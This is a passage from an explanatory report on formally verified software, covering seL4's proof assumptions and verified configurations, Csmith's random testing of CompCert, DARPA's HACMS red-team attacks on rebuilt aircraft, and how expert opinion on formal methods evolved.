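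The 2009 figure of 224 cycles came from a specially optimised route through the C code, called the "fast path", which the team had not yet verified. The result still showed that code simple enough to verify could be fast. By 2014 the team had proved the fast path correct as well.

### What the team assumed, and what it proved later

In 2009 the team assumed that the GCC compiler translated the kernel correctly, that the assembly code was right, that about 1,200 lines of boot code left the machine in a proper starting state, and that the hardware worked. The proof also did not check that the developers managed the processor's caches correctly, as they had to.

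In 2013, Sewell, Myreen and Klein removed the compiler from this list for some processors. Their tool takes the finished binary, works out what it does from a formal model of the processor, and uses automatic solvers to prove that this matches the C code's meaning as defined in Isabelle. If GCC gave an ambiguous part of C a different meaning from the one used in the proof, the check would fail. Heiser preferred this check to using CompCert. It requires trusting the solvers, and the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* says that two of them give less assurance than Isabelle.

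The other additions were proofs of two security properties, integrity and confidentiality. Integrity means that a program can't change data without authorisation, and confidentiality means that it can't learn information without authorisation. Both depend on setting up the system properly, since no kernel can separate two programs if the setup gives them access to each other's memory. The team proved these properties of the abstract specification, with much less effort than the original proof took.

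Refinement does not always preserve confidentiality. Suppose a kernel ran the motor thread when a secret bit was 1 and the logging thread when it was 0. The abstract scheduler allows either choice, so this kernel would satisfy it, but any program that could tell which thread had run would learn the secret. The confidentiality theorem therefore applies to groups of threads, called domains, that take turns on a schedule fixed in advance. Until recently, developers had to build one schedule into the kernel for the system's whole lifetime, which made the guarantee hard to use. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 proof work, has since designed and verified a way to switch between schedules, for example after start-up.

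The remaining assumptions matter in practice. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, but every kind of unverified kernel code has had small defects. This is the developers' own account, although outsiders have also attacked systems built on seL4.

A serious example became known in July 2026. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a fault in cache maintenance on 32-bit Arm processors. The kernel did not check whether a page of memory was still mapped before working on its cache entries, so a program with enough capabilities could crash the whole system. The fault was in every earlier version, including verified ones. The theorem was still true, because the proof assumes that cache maintenance is correct, but anyone told only that a verified kernel can't crash would have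 been misled. Anthropic reported some of the problems fixed in the next release, 17.0.0, which followed an audit of the code that the proofs don't cover.

### Which versions are verified today

seL4 has grown to about 12,000 lines of C, according to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 microkernel*, a page by the research group that created it. A proof applies to a particular configuration, meaning a type of processor together with a choice of kernel features. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with the proofs that Proofcraft completed in June and August 2026.

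| Configuration | C code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary matches C code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm with support for virtual machines | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, since August 2026 | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes, but fast path in progress | Yes | Sources differ |
| 64-bit Intel | Yes, without fast path | No | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V with real-time features | Yes, since June 2026 | No | No |

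The Foundation's page lists nothing for the binary proof on RISC-V, but *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, 2026) lists it as complete.

Whether an seL4 proof applies depends on the exact board and settings, so someone choosing hardware should check both. Of the physical RISC-V boards in the seL4 Foundation's *Supported platforms*, only the HiFive Unleashed has an applicable proof. Even on 32-bit Arm, which has the most extensive proofs, the security and binary proofs cover a configuration without floating-point support.

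New processors can also require new kinds of proof. The 64-bit Arm version supports virtual processors and floating-point arithmetic, and both leave data in physical registers when the kernel switches from one program to another. Barry (2026), of Proofcraft, says that the security proofs required new techniques to handle this leftover data.

The real-time version of seL4 lets a critical task share a processor with less important ones by limiting how much time each may use. Proofcraft calls it the kernel's largest new feature and is now extending its proof to 64-bit Arm.

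### Multicore processors and timing

All these proofs apply to a kernel running on a single processor core, although most modern processors have several. seL4 has a multicore version, but it is unverified and has had bugs. Proofcraft is working on a simpler arrangement, a multikernel, in which each core runs its own copy of seL4. The proof would be much harder if several cores could change the same kernel data at once, and running separate copies avoids this. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules the project to finish in the third quarter of 2028.

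The correctness theorem guarantees that a system call will finish, but not how soon. The seL4 team once had a separate analysis that gave safe upper limits on running time, but it lapsed after Arm stopped publishing how long its processors' instructions take and the kernel changed a great deal. Sillitoe writes that seL4 lost its hard real-time guarantees as a result. Heiser reports that his group has now redone the analysis for some open-source RISC-V processors.

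Timing can also reveal secrets. A program's memory use changes what is in the processor's cache, which affects how quickly the next program's memory accesses finish. The next program may be able to learn something about the first by measuring its own speed. The confidentiality proof does not rule this out, because its model of the processor leaves out time.

The seL4 researchers have proposed a defence called time protection. When the kernel switches between domains, it clears this leftover state and then waits until a fixed moment before starting the next domain. An attacker should then see the same timing whatever the previous program did. But the kernel can clear this state only where the processor provides a way to do so. Sison (2026) recounts that all the Intel-type and Arm processors Qian Ge tested lacked instructions to clear many parts of it, so the kernel could not close some of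 the channels. In a September talk, *Where are we with Time Protection*, Sison (2026) was still setting out the steps needed to prove that seL4's newest mechanisms enforce time protection.

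## What happened when outsiders tried to break the verified systems?

Most of the evidence so far about how well CompCert and seL4 work comes from people who built or sold them. Two outside groups have also tested them at length. Compiler researchers at the University of Utah spent three years looking for bugs in C compilers, including CompCert. Between 2012 and 2017, a red team (specialists asked to test a system's security by trying to break in) attacked vehicles that had been rebuilt, some of them around seL4, with funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency.

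### Random programs with one right answer

The Utah group wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes how they used it. The testers compile each program with several compilers and run the results. Each compiled program prints a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its global variables. The testers don't need to know the correct checksum beforehand, because if the checksums differ, at least one compiler is wrong. With three or more compilers, they can suspect the one that disagrees with the majority.

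Comparing compilers' results on random programs works only if each program has a single correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose among several options. If a random program overflowed a signed integer, two correct compilers could produce different results, and the testers would waste time on a bug that did not exist.

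Csmith avoids some of these hazards by giving variables initial values and never writing recursive functions. It also replaces risky arithmetic with calls to small functions that check the numbers first, so the earlier division fragment could appear only with a guard around it. Pointers are harder to make safe. Suppose Csmith has written a loop that begins by storing 3 through a pointer p, which refers to an ordinary variable, and later adds a statement to the loop that sets p to null. The first pass would be fine, but the second would store through a null pointer, which is undefined. Csmith therefore analyses the whole loop again after completing it, and deletes statements from the end until the program is safe.

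The vote could mislead the testers if most compilers made the same mistake, but Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer. A more serious limit was that Csmith in 2011 generated no floating-point arithmetic, strings, unions, function pointers or dynamic memory allocation. It mainly targeted the "middle end" of a compiler, which transforms and optimises the program in an intermediate language.

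Over three years the group reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. These included 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, the two main free compilers, and GCC's developers considered 25 of the GCC bugs serious enough to block a release. Every compiler crashed on some valid program and silently translated another one wrongly, and the five commercial compilers each did both within a few hours of testing. Turning off optimisation, as some makers of critical software did, gave only partial protection, because 23 of the bugs in GCC and LLVM appeared with the optimiser off.

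### What Csmith found in CompCert

CompCert had bugs too, and some produced wrong code without warning. One involved a function that returns `-1 <= (1 && x)`, where x is an unsigned integer. The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, and C treats it as a signed number, so the comparison is true and the function should return 1. CompCert 1.6 produced code that returned 0. This bug and five similar ones were in the front end, which translated C into the language where the proof began. Leroy responded partly by extending the proof to cover C's rules for converting between integer types.

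Two other bugs came from a mistake in the specification. On the PowerPC, one instruction that reserves stack space can hold only a signed 16-bit number, which can't go below −32,768. CompCert's formal description of the processor left out this limit, so the compiler could output the instruction with −44,432. The assembler rejected it, so no wrong program resulted. But the proof could not have caught the mistake, because the instruction was valid according to the formal description.

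The testers also found a handful of crashes, but no bugs in CompCert's middle end, which Leroy had proved correct. They had found middle-end bugs in every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only one of these compilers in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors. Yang and colleagues had tested it for about six CPU-years.

In a separate experiment with a million random programs, the group measured wrong-code rates of about 54 in a million for GCC 4.5.0 and 2 in a million for LLVM 2.8. LLVM's developers had by then fixed dozens of bugs that Csmith had exposed. An unverified compiler can therefore do nearly as well as CompCert on this test if its developers fix every reported bug. CompCert's score is less impressive than the fact that its optimisations were already correct before the group tested them.

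John Regehr, a member of the Utah group, later tested CompCert again because it had gained several new features. One was inlining, which replaces a function call with a copy of the function's body. Leroy had once told him that inlining would be very difficult to handle in CompCert. Regehr ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 without inlining and another million through version 2.1 with heavy inlining, and found no wrong code in either run.

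Regehr compared CompCert with the compilers GCC and Clang, both with optimisation off. GCC failed once in the first million programs, and neither GCC nor Clang failed in the second million, so the test hardly distinguished the three compilers. In CompCert's favour, Regehr argued that it produces faster code than the other two do without optimisation, and that with optimisation on they would mistranslate a few programs in a million. Even a clean run of a million programs doesn't rule out rare faults, since a compiler that mistranslated three such programs in a million would still have about a 5% chance of passing.

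Leroy replied that Csmith had been a great help in another way, by finding several cases where CompCert's new support for 64-bit integers was incomplete and the compiler stopped with an internal error. The theorem allows CompCert to fail in this way.

Since then, people have found more bugs in the unproved steps at the end of compilation. Monniaux and Boulmé describe one in the code that copies blocks of memory. On four families of processors, it could produce a wrong program with no error message. Another bug made CompCert print the inputs of a rarely used floating-point instruction in the wrong order. The 2011 version of Csmith could not have found that bug, because it generated no floating-point arithmetic.

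They also found mistakes in the formal description of which registers certain instructions overwrite. These caused no wrong code, because CompCert happened not to keep anything important in those registers. But a developer could have added an optimisation that used them, proved it correct, and still ended up with a compiler that produced wrong code. Testers later found that the bugs in verified distributed systems were also in specifications and unproved code.

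### Attacking a quadcopter and a helicopter

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme, or HACMS, set out to build vehicles that could resist remote attacks. The existence of seL4 and CompCert had helped persuade DARPA that this was feasible. The aircraft team worked on an open-source quadcopter, which all the researchers could study, and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots, which only people connected with Boeing could work on. According to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*, this part of the programme cost $18 million over four and a half years. Boeing's partners were Rockwell Collins, the software company Galois, the University of Minnesota and the seL4 group.

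Draper Laboratory, a non-profit engineering company, led the Red Team. Its subcontractor Assured Information Security, a penetration-testing company, carried out most of the attacks. The programme assumed that attackers would know everything about a vehicle but could not physically touch it, so the Red Team received the source code and design documents. Fisher, the programme's first manager, adds in *DARPA’s HACMS Program* that Red Team members sat in on design meetings.

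The Red Team attacked the original vehicles, then the rebuilt ones at the end of each of three 18-month phases. Fisher and colleagues describe six-week attack periods for the original vehicles and the first two phases.

| Test | Software | Extra access for the Red Team | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of programme | Original | None | The Red Team could take control of both aircraft |
| Phase 1 | Quadcopter largely rewritten, without seL4 | None | No break-in |
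| Phase 2 | Both aircraft, with seL4 on the mission computer | Full control of the Linux partition | No remote break-in, and no escape from the partition |
| Phase 3 | As in Phase 2, with further verified parts | Malicious software already on board Little Bird | Attack did not affect safe flight, but the Red Team found other weaknesses |

In the first test, the Red Team took over the quadcopter in flight and locked out its operator. The team could also have crashed the Little Bird helicopter or sent it anywhere they liked, according to Klein, Andronick and colleagues in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. DARPA's *HACMS* recounts that Boeing's engineers had believed the helicopter was immune to such attacks.

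The rebuilt quadcopter of Phase 1 withstood six weeks of wireless attacks. For a harder test in Phase 2, the researchers gave the quadcopter the same layout as Little Bird, with a mission computer to communicate with the ground and direct the flight plan, and a separate flight computer to keep the aircraft stable. On both aircraft, the mission computer now ran seL4 with two partitions. One contained the critical software, and the other contained Linux and the camera software, both unverified. The Red Team received administrator rights in the Linux partition, as if an attack had already succeeded there. It destroyed the camera software while the quadcopter was flying, but it could not interfere with the flight.

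In a February 2017 test near Mesa, Arizona, Little Bird flew a mission with people on board while under attack from compromised camera software and from a virus that had entered through a USB stick during maintenance. Klein and colleagues report that some subsystems failed but that the safety pilot never had to touch the controls.

### What seL4 contributed

The quadcopter resisted the Phase 1 attacks without seL4, although these results are often presented as a success for seL4. The researchers had replaced most of the quadcopter's software with about 80,000 lines of new code. They wrote much of it in Ivory, a language that Galois designed to make memory errors such as buffer overflows impossible. They also proved that the quadcopter would discard any message that was malformed or did not come from an authenticated sender. The original quadcopter had no security, so any competent redesign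 would have made it much harder to attack.

seL4 mattered from Phase 2 onwards, when the attackers started inside the mission computer. Klein and colleagues explain how Boeing's engineers, who were not specialists in verification, adapted Little Bird. Its mission computer had originally run one large program on Linux. They first moved that program into a virtual machine on seL4, which by itself made nothing safer. Then they split it into parts that could communicate only through a few narrow channels. Finally, they rewrote the most important parts, including communications and cryptography, and left the camera software in its own Linux virtual machine.

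seL4 prevents an attacker who controls the camera software from accessing the memory of the other parts, where the cryptographic keys are. The redesign also leaves no direct channel from the camera software to the flight computer. If the engineers had left one, the attacker could have used it without violating any theorem about seL4. The attacker can still send false data to the software that manages the mission. This software is written in Ivory, so the data should not be able to corrupt its memory, but it still has to check whether the data make sense.

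HACMS compared the vehicles before and after the whole redesign. It did not test the same design on a good unverified kernel, so the results can't show how much the proof added beyond careful isolation alone. They do show that a design that relied heavily on seL4's isolation withstood attackers who had strong reason to look for a way around it.

The proof was also less complete than some accounts suggest. In Quanta Magazine's *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (2016), Fisher said that the researchers had a machine-checked proof that the Red Team could not leave its partition. But Klein and colleagues list only functional correctness for the version of seL4 that supports virtual machines, and they describe the link between the kernel's theorems and the security of the whole aircraft as informal. The guarantee therefore depended on both proofs and engineering judgement, so the attacks were more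 informative than they would have been if everything had been proved.

### What the Red Team still found

DARPA says that "the system has yet to be successfully hacked", but the Red Team reported vulnerabilities that remained in the finished vehicles. In its final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the team also said that it had found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or failures of isolation in the verified components it assessed at the end. It considered the vehicles' security unprecedented against many important kinds of attack.

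Some failures came from specifications that did not capture what people wanted. One aircraft could leave the area that its software was supposed to keep it in. The Red Team could make a ground vehicle hit obstacles because its designers had poorly modeled how quickly it could slow down. In both cases, the software could meet its specification and still behave dangerously, the problem De Millo and colleagues raised in 1979.

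The Red Team also found communications flaws in the final vehicles that corresponded to nearly every critical one in the originals. DARPA had decided early on to leave much of this area out of the programme, so these flaws do not count against the proofs, though they would still matter to anyone who flew the aircraft. Draper Laboratory also warned that people without specialist training could misuse the verification tools and believe they had stronger guarantees than they did.

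The two accounts are compatible only if "hacked" means taking over a vehicle by one of the routes the programme set out to close. DARPA also reports that contestants at DEF CON, a large hackers' conference, failed to hack the drone, but does not say how many tried or how long they had.

### How much a failed attack proves

A failure to break in is evidence only about the attacks that people tried and the access they had. The HACMS attackers had a few weeks at a time and were not allowed to use jamming or attack the hardware. Other attackers might have more time or better ideas. The proof of seL4 covers every possible sequence of system calls, which testing cannot do.

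However, attacks on the real machine can reveal errors in the model that a proof relies on. Csmith exposed a missing limit in CompCert's description of the PowerPC, and the Red Team exposed a faulty model of braking. Rechecking the proofs would not have revealed either mistake. Klein and colleagues say that the Red Team was given so much access partly because it might find assumptions that the researchers had overlooked. Fisher told Quanta Magazine that the failed attack on Little Bird was "consistent with the theorem, but it's good to check".

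Such tests can also persuade people who would never read a proof. Few people at DARPA could have judged seL4's proof, which runs to about 480,000 lines, but they could understand that professional attackers had failed despite having the source code and six weeks. This was much more convincing because the Red Team had taken control of the same helicopter before the redesign, so its failure was harder to blame on a lack of skill. Csmith had likewise found wrong code in every other compiler. Fisher recalled that the Red Team's result "made all of DARPA stand up" and see that it could use the technology in systems it cared about.

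People can also read too much into a test they find easy to understand. Berard and Kreckel cite the Csmith study in their safety argument for Framatome's nuclear control systems, as independent confirmation that CompCert has a bug rate "orders of magnitude below" that of ordinary compilers. The study supports the view that CompCert was unusually reliable, but its experiment on error rates covered only GCC and LLVM, not CompCert. Their safety argument is stronger because they also cite the proof, acknowledge the parts of CompCert that it leaves out, and avoid CompCert's unproved extensions.

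## Did the two projects change expert opinion, or would it have changed anyway

The best evidence that CompCert and seL4 changed anyone's mind concerns DARPA's decision to fund the HACMS programme. DARPA had been paying for it for years by the time the Red Team failed to break into the rebuilt aircraft, so someone at the agency must have believed in the idea before there were any results. The other evidence is thinner, and much of it comes from people who built the two systems or already worked on formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software, of which large proofs are only one kind). Overall, the evidence suggests that the projects persuaded some funders and systems researchers that a realistic program could be proved correct, but they seem to have done much less to persuade people that a proof was worth its cost.

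### Why DARPA paid for HACMS

Fisher and colleagues list about a dozen verified programs that existed by 2017, including file systems, a web browser and a garbage collector. They single out seL4 and CompCert, writing that the existence of these two was "crucial to DARPA's decision" to fund HACMS because it gave the agency confidence that the programme "had some chance of succeeding".

This is unusually good evidence because Kathleen Fisher started and managed the programme, so she was describing a decision she had taken part in. A good deal of money depended on that decision, and she credited outsiders rather than DARPA's own foresight. CompCert does not appear in the paper's description of how the aircraft were rebuilt, so its value to DARPA seems to have been as an example of what was possible. seL4 is a harder case because it was both an example and a component. An agency that wanted to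 isolate the software on a helicopter would have had a use for a verified kernel even if it had never doubted that one could be built.

The statement also calls for caution because it is a recollection, published five years after the programme began, when the programme had gone well. "Some chance of succeeding" is a low bar for DARPA, which exists to fund research that may fail, and the statement concerns only one decision by one agency. Still, nothing else in the record links the two projects so directly to an institution's later actions.

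### Prizes and outside opinion

Ng's university course slides, *Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, list four prizes for seL4. It won a best-paper award in 2009 at SOSP, a leading operating-systems conference. In 2010, the magazine of the ACM, the main professional society for computing, selected it as a research highlight. The ACM's operating-systems group added it to its hall of fame in 2019, and it won the ACM's Software System Award in 2022. CompCert won the Software System Award for 2021.

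The 2009 award is the most informative of these because it came within months of the proof's completion, from operating-systems researchers, few of whom had anything to gain from the success of formal methods. The later prizes recognise lasting influence, but they don't show who was influenced or what those people did differently. Researchers can also admire a proof without intending to attempt one themselves.

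John Regehr's opinion is better evidence than most, because he is known for finding bugs in compilers and had no stake in either project. He wrote in a blog post, *The Future of Compiler Correctness*, that researchers had studied verified compilation for many years but had produced only one verified compiler he would call useful, CompCert. In another post, *The Last Mile for a Verification Problem*, he called the seL4 proof "extremely impressive".

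Some people were still sceptical in September 2013, when a contributor to a cryptography mailing list cited CompCert as an example of what formal verification could do. Jones (2013), in *The Case for Formal Verification*, called the claim that CompCert was a verified compiler "wildly overstated", though he allowed that CompCert was a good start. Newsham (2013), writing under the same title the next day, answered that most of Jones's objections were ridiculous. One of those objections was that CompCert gives no guarantee for programs with undefined behaviour. Newsham pointed out that a proof shows only that the compiler matches its specification, and can't repair the specification.

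By the time of this quarrel, the debate had moved a long way from 1979, when De Millo and colleagues called it impossible to verify any large and flexible system. Jones was arguing about what the word "verified" should be allowed to mean, and did not claim that verifying such systems was impossible. But a few people who chose to post on a mailing list are not a representative sample of experts, and there is no record of what either man had thought ten years earlier.

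A survey from Japan, first published in March 2012, gives a fuller picture of informed outside opinion. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (Hashimoto, Maeda and colleagues, 2026 translation) compared three ways of verifying an operating system. It rated proof assistants "excellent" for the range of properties they can prove, but only "fair" on cost. Model checking, in which a tool explores every state a program can reach, was rated "good" on both. Safe programming languages, which rule out certain errors automatically, were rated "fair" on properties and "excellent" on cost.

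Three years after the seL4 proof, these outsiders accepted it as a success and concluded that research projects had already shown that an operating system could be verified directly. The remaining task was to verify larger and more practical systems. They thought it more realistic to do this by combining several methods, as the developers of Microsoft's experimental system Verve had done, than by producing more proofs like seL4's. Verve's developers wrote most of the system in a safe language and used an automatic solver to verify the small core that the language could not cover. Writing that core and its specification took about nine person-months, and the solver then checked it in under five minutes.

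### What the insiders concede

Most of the enthusiastic testimony comes from people who worked on the two projects. They had strong reasons to promote their work, so readers should discount their praise and give more weight to their concessions.

June Andronick, one of the leaders of the seL4 proof work, gave a talk on the kernel's successes, *Successes in Deployed Verified Software (and Insights on Key Social Factors)* (2019). She listed users in the car, aviation, space and defence industries, but admitted that verified software had not become standard practice. She recalled that Tony Hoare had expected companies to adopt it for fear of expensive lawsuits. By 2009 he had realised that this fear was not enough, because a company could always defend itself by showing that it had followed the state of the art, which did not include proof. He had come to think that lower costs would be a far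 more effective incentive.

Gernot Heiser said in a 2025 keynote, which Ng quotes, that seL4 is difficult to deploy because it provides few of the services people expect from an operating system. He also said there is limited assurance that a system built on it is "secure in any real sense".

### What 130 experts said in 2020

*The 2020 Expert Survey on Formal Methods* (Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 2020) is the largest collection of opinion. It marked the 25th anniversary of a conference on industrial uses of formal methods. Of the 170 prominent people in the field who were invited to answer its 30 questions, 130 did so in June 2020, including three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

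| Question | Most common answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|
| What impact have formal methods had on industrial software development? | Partial success, 63.8% | Partial failure 29.2%, success 3.1%, failure 2.3% |
| Are they ready for extensive use in industry? | Only to a limited extent, 67.7% | Yes 26.9%, no 3.8% |
| Will they eventually spread more widely in industry? | Probably, 52.3% | Definitely 37.7%, probably not 6.9% |
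| Is a major breakthrough coming? | Not really, 33.8% | Within 10 years 30.0%, within 25 years 6.9% |

(The remaining respondents gave no opinion.)

The respondents were moderately hopeful, as one would expect of people who had given their careers to the subject, but they did not single out large proofs. When asked where in a system's development formal methods were likely to be most useful, 77.7% chose generating test cases, and only 45.4% chose certifying that the final code is correct. Respondents could pick up to eight answers, so they did not have to choose between the two. In their comments on breakthroughs, the recent example they gave was progress in automatic solvers, not CompCert or seL4. Garavel and colleagues remark that "heavyweight" methods based on proof have clear potential, but that "their success stories are isolated".

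The survey also printed short signed statements by 111 of the experts. Only three mention either project: Klein's, Leroy's, and one by David Monniaux, who works on CompCert. This is weak evidence, because the organisers had asked for future challenges and the contributors' own work, which gave them little reason to praise other people's projects. Still, if most of the field had seen these proofs as the event that changed its prospects, at least a few more people would probably have said so. Leroy came close, writing that formal methods had reached a milestone in the previous 15 years, with proofs of functional correctness for the actual source code of reusable systems software.

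A more basic limitation is that the survey recorded opinion only once, eleven years after the seL4 proof, and there is no matching earlier survey. Gleirscher and Marmsoler (2020), in *Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering*, come closer to measuring a change. They surveyed professionals in Europe and North America and found an increased intent to use formal methods in industry. But their finding covers all formal methods, and someone who intends to use a model checker has not necessarily been influenced by a proof about a kernel.

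### A researcher who left the field, and came back

Alastair Donaldson's career is some evidence against the view that the two projects transformed the field. He worked mainly on formal methods from 2003 to 2015, when both proofs were finished and became famous, but began moving into fuzzing around 2014. He calls the two projects, along with a Microsoft tool for checking device drivers, "islands of success" in a field whose practical impact was otherwise very limited.

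Donaldson's main project until then had been GPUVerify, a tool for programs that run thousands of threads at once on a graphics processor. It tried to prove that no two threads could access the same memory at the same time in a way that made the result unpredictable. Such a clash always involves exactly two threads, so his team made the problem manageable by checking only an arbitrary pair, with a cautious approximation of what the others might do. The tool handled most of the programs in public test collections and found some real bugs, but its behaviour was erratic. Switching automatic solvers could change the running time dramatically, and simplifying the program could make the proof much slower for no apparent reason. When the tool failed, it reported a possible error that looked at first glance just like a real one.

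People who heard Donaldson talk about GPUVerify often asked whether they could trust the compiler. A colleague suggested that he try something like Csmith, the Utah group's generator of random C programs. An undergraduate, Christopher Lidbury, adapted Csmith for graphics processors, and the adapted version found more than 50 compiler bugs. It raised no false alarms, and the developers fixed the bugs it found. Donaldson later founded a company based on a related technique, and Google bought the company in 2018.

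So the tool that gave CompCert its most impressive independent test also helped to draw a verification researcher into testing. He complained that large proofs did not scale, not that they were impossible, and he cites the size of the CompCert and seL4 proofs and the work it took to update seL4's after a change. A success of this kind can refute the belief that nobody can prove a realistic system correct, and also give people who think proof takes too much work a precise figure to quote.

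Donaldson came back because of AI. He found that the best models of late 2025 were much better at formal proof than their predecessors, and with their help he proved a sizeable theorem in Lean, which he had never used before. In 2026 he and his collaborators began Keystone, a project funded by the British research agency ARIA to build verified software for running large language models. One person's career can't establish what a whole field thought, but Donaldson knew about both flagship projects when he left, and he came back only after AI had made proofs easier to produce.

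### Faster machines and better tools

Fisher attributed the revival of formal methods to several developments and never claimed that the two projects had caused it by themselves. The abstract for *Using Formal Methods to Eliminate Exploitable Bugs*, an August 2015 talk, lists faster processors, better proof assistants, logics designed for reasoning about low-level code, more automation, and the decision to develop code and proof together instead of trying to verify existing programs. The 2017 paper gives a similar list and adds that some critical systems had become too complex to manage without such tools.

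Much of the automation came from SAT solvers. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and looks for a way to set each variable to true or false that makes the whole formula true. To search for a bug, a tool can write a formula that is true only if the program misbehaves. If the solver finds a solution, it has found the bug. If it shows that no solution exists, the program is free of that bug in the cases the formula covers. An SMT solver does the same for formulas that also include whole numbers, arrays and other kinds of data.

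Fisher and colleagues cite an experiment in which Daniel Le Berre and others ran the winners of annual solver competitions from 2002 to 2011 on the same computer with the same problems. The best solver of 2002 needed about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 problems, and the best of 2011 needed about 40 seconds. Because the hardware was the same, this 25-fold gain came entirely from better algorithms and programming. Users also benefited from faster machines.

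Better SAT and SMT solvers can explain the growth of automatic tools, but they did little for the CompCert and seL4 proofs, which people constructed by hand in Rocq and Isabelle. Better proof assistants did help make both proofs possible, so the projects were partly a result of better tools. They would have been much harder to carry out ten years earlier, however determined the people were.

Demand was changing as well. In 2010 Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage showed that anyone who could plug a device into a car's diagnostic port could replace the software on every computer in the car. In 2011 they did it in four ways without touching the car. One used a song that played normally on a PC but took over the car's CD player. DARPA started HACMS the following year. DARPA might not have looked for verified kernels without this problem, and it might have looked for a different solution if no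 verified kernel had existed.

### Methods that spread without a flagship

Several other formal methods spread largely before CompCert and seL4, or independently of them, which suggests that the whole field was not waiting for these two projects.

Microsoft's tool for device drivers, the third of Donaldson's islands, checks whether a driver follows the rules for using the Windows kernel's functions. In 2004, before either proof was finished, its developers described how they had brought it into use inside Microsoft. Hashimoto and colleagues later judged the tool practical, and by then Microsoft was shipping it with its standard kit for driver developers. The same article described seL4 as a research operating system.

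Facebook's Infer is a static analysis tool, which examines a program's text without running it. Fisher and colleagues report that it processed thousands of code changes a day, in less than ten minutes each, so the company could require programmers to deal with the results before adding their changes. To be this fast, it looked for only a few kinds of error, such as the use of null pointers. It could persuade people gradually, because a company could try it on one team and see whether it found anything.

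Engineers at Amazon Web Services had their own reason to take up model checking. Their systems were so large that a one-in-a-million event happened every second, and testing and intuition were poor at finding designs that would fail in such cases. They wrote models of their designs and used a tool to explore every state those models could reach. The engineer who introduced the technique gave his colleagues a tutorial in which he avoided the terms "formal methods" and "model checking" and called it "exhaustively testable pseudo-code". He would have had little need to avoid those terms if seL4 had made formal methods respectable among Amazon's programmers. Some of the experts surveyed in 2020 similarly said that a tool usually gets a new name once it succeeds, probably to avoid the stigma.

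Hardware is another case. Respondents to the survey by Garavel and colleagues generally treated it as the field where formal methods had already succeeded. One of them, Warren Hunt, wrote that microprocessor makers save tens of millions of dollars a year by proving parts of their designs correct. The benefit was easy to see because a proof could replace a huge amount of simulation.

These companies' well-documented reasons are cost, scale and convenience, though nobody has shown that seL4 and CompCert had no influence on them.

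### Whole systems that changed less

Other teams had proved complete systems correct. Comparing those systems with CompCert and seL4 is probably the best way to test whether a successful proof is enough to change experts' minds.

KIT was the first operating-system kernel to have its code verified directly. It consisted of about 300 lines of machine language for an imaginary computer, and its author proved that the programs running on it could not interfere with one another. KIT came from Computational Logic, Inc. (CLI), in Austin, Texas, which in 1989 published a "verified stack" made up of a processor design, an assembler and a compiler for a small programming language. The proofs of these parts fitted together, so a theorem about a program in the high-level language also held for the compiled program on the processor as described. KIT was not part of the stack because it was written for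 a different machine. The stack covered more of the system from top to bottom than either CompCert or seL4 would twenty years later.

Verisoft, a German government-funded project that started in 2003, was even more ambitious. It set out to verify a processor, a compiler, a kernel and applications, largely in Isabelle, the proof assistant that the seL4 team used. In their 2009 paper on seL4, Klein and colleagues acknowledged that Verisoft had shown that such a stack could be verified, although some of its proofs were unfinished. They added that the project had accepted a slowdown of two orders of magnitude in its simplified kernel, that its compiler did not optimise, and that hardly anyone used its processor. Klein and colleagues were describing a rival project, but Verisoft had made these choices deliberately, to make the whole system easier to verify.

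Neither CLI's stack nor Verisoft seems to have changed expectations much outside verification research. Fisher and colleagues write that until recently nobody could verify software complex enough to be useful, which implies that KIT was too simple to be useful. Their list of verified systems omits both projects, and the Japanese survey does not discuss Verisoft.

CLI's work was not a failure, however. ACL2, the successor to the theorem prover behind KIT, was in daily use at several companies by 2020, according to Matt Kaufmann, one of its developers. Hunt, who reported the savings at chip makers, had designed CLI's verified processor. The stack may have mattered more for helping people and tools develop than as a demonstration, and that kind of influence seldom shows up in statements about who persuaded whom.

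### Challenges in place of demonstrations

Some researchers tried to move the field by setting a common problem. In 2003 Hoare proposed, as a grand challenge for computer science, a "verifying compiler" that would use automatic reasoning to check that each program it compiled was correct. Despite the similar name, this is different from a verified compiler like CompCert.

The closest thing to Hoare's proposal in use today is a family of tools that includes Dafny. The programmer specifies what each part of a program should do, and the tool turns this into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT solver. Donaldson reports that Amazon Web Services has used Dafny heavily, but that engineers there have seen verified code fail verification after small, seemingly unrelated edits. The programmer also has to supply loop invariants, which are statements that stay true each time a loop repeats. In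 the 2020 survey, Klaus Havelund called finding these the main challenge for formal methods and wrote that "we still can't get around that barrier". Hoare's proposal gave many groups a shared aim, but it did not produce a single result that an outsider could inspect.

The POPLmark challenge of 2005 was much smaller. Its organisers, who were programming-language researchers, asked others to check some standard proofs about a small language in any proof assistant they liked. They hoped that every paper in their field would eventually come with machine-checked proofs. Because the problem was short, many people could attempt it and compare the tools. Leroy submitted a solution while working on CompCert.

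The habit spread, but slowly. Donaldson writes that until a few years ago only groups with years of expertise would usually attempt such proofs, and that AI is now making them routine. POPLmark began before Leroy published his first full account of CompCert in 2006, so programming-language researchers were already becoming more interested in proof assistants. CompCert probably strengthened that interest but did not start it.

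### What set CompCert and seL4 apart
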